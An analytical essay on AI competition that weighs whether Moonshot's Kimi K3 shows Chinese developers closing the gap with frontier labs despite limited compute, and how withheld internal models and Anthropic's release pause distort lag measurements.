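In July 2026 SemiAnalysis described Chinese developers as "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, announced Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

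Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and scaling01 points out that 24 of them test vision or agents, while none tests long inputs or cybersecurity. Independent results were more uneven. Kimi K3 beat every other model at designing web pages and was among the best at writing efficient code for AI chips, but it did worse on FrontierMath than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. This single model shows the same pattern as the 17 benchmarks.

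How much of Kimi K3's success remains unexplained depends on which index is used to measure its lag behind the leaders. If Moonshot had a tenth of the leaders' compute, a lag of 1.5 months would leave a factor of about 7 in compute unexplained, and a lag of 5.3 months would leave about 3.3. Moonshot hasn't published enough for outsiders to check the assumed tenfold gap.

Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, used Kimi K3 to argue for the scarcity account. According to The Decoder, she said that Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips, and that a small company with good judgement can reduce the compute needed for a leading model. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis agreed that a talented team with strong research had made up for much of the shortage. Mooncake is a plausible example of scarcity directing invention, but neither Somaia nor Patel says how much compute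 it or any other invention saved, or whether a richer company would have built something similar. Moonshot's small staff is also weak evidence, because it doesn't show that the company got by with few chips.

Kimi K3 itself doesn't look like the product of a company economising on everything. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. From a remark by the chief executive of the coding company Cursor, scaling01 infers that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. If so, Moonshot beat Opus 4.8 on many tests with a model nearly twice as large, which suggests ample resources as much as efficiency. (The comparison would be fairer if both companies disclosed how many parameters their models use for each token.)

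Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone". The timing supports this, as Lambert argued about Fable 5. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3 was announced, and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven days before, so any teacher that Moonshot used heavily was probably an older model that Kimi K3 now surpasses on many tests. A student model can surpass its teacher through reinforcement learning, or by learning from several teachers with different strengths, but only if its developer has good methods of its own. Bakker's claim still allows that distillation could have cut the compute Moonshot needed several-fold, while leaving plenty of work for its engineers.

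The November reporting makes Patel's point about chips rented abroad the most serious objection to the scarcity argument. If compute alone determined how often Moonshot could release a model, losing half of it would double the interval. Moonshot expects at least a doubling, which suggests that half or more of its usable compute is overseas. This inference is rough, and a company that rents chips may still have far fewer than its rivals. But if inventiveness had largely replaced chips at Moonshot, losing access to them would not slow its releases so much.

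### Models that the public can't use

All these lags start from a leading model's public release, but companies have their models earlier and sometimes never release the best ones. In the clearest case, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company announced it for limited use on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, reached the public in June. The two have nearly the same estimated capability, 161 for Mythos Preview and 160 for Fable 5.

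This changes the apparent position of Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which had reached Fable 5's level when its weights came out on 1 December. Depending on the starting date, Ergo's lag was:

| Date from which the lag is counted | Lag |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's public release | 175 days |
| Mythos Preview's announcement | 238 days |
| Mythos Preview's internal availability | 280 days |

These range from under six months to about nine. The February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later announced, and Amazon presumably had Ergo for some time before releasing it. A fair comparison would use internal dates for both companies, which outsiders rarely know.

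Release delays aren't new. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, and Fable 5 about 114 days after Mythos Preview probably finished. Delays therefore make public lags too short in every period, so they don't by themselves explain why lags seemed to shrink. Withholding a model far ahead of the rest has a larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. The usual lag would not show such a jump at first, because it measures the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level, and a new model above that level doesn't change that date.

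The alternative is to ask when followers will reach the leaders' present level, which requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Individual projections for Moonshot and Z.ai were just under nine months. On the index that Raschka uses, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Followers may have moved faster than scaling01 expected, but the two indexes can disagree by several months, so this doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

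Anthropic's latest decisions will further distort public comparisons. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Followers will appear to gain on Anthropic during the pause because the public can't measure the models it keeps internal. The pretraining delay slows Anthropic's actual progress, so it could also narrow the real gap.

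How much they gain will depend on where their progress comes from. Writing about such pauses in December in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate Chinese developers' own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation and help from American models. If every leading company paused for six weeks, an independent follower four months behind would cut its lag to about two and a half months. A follower that depended entirely on the leaders would soon run out of new material and slow down too, returning its lag to four months.

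Anthropic's pause is a weaker test because OpenAI and Google can continue, and followers can learn from their models instead. Followers' scores on private tests would still be informative, particularly in areas where Anthropic is strongest. If their progress in those areas slowed within a few months of Anthropic's last release, while their supply of chips stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that they had been copying Anthropic's models.
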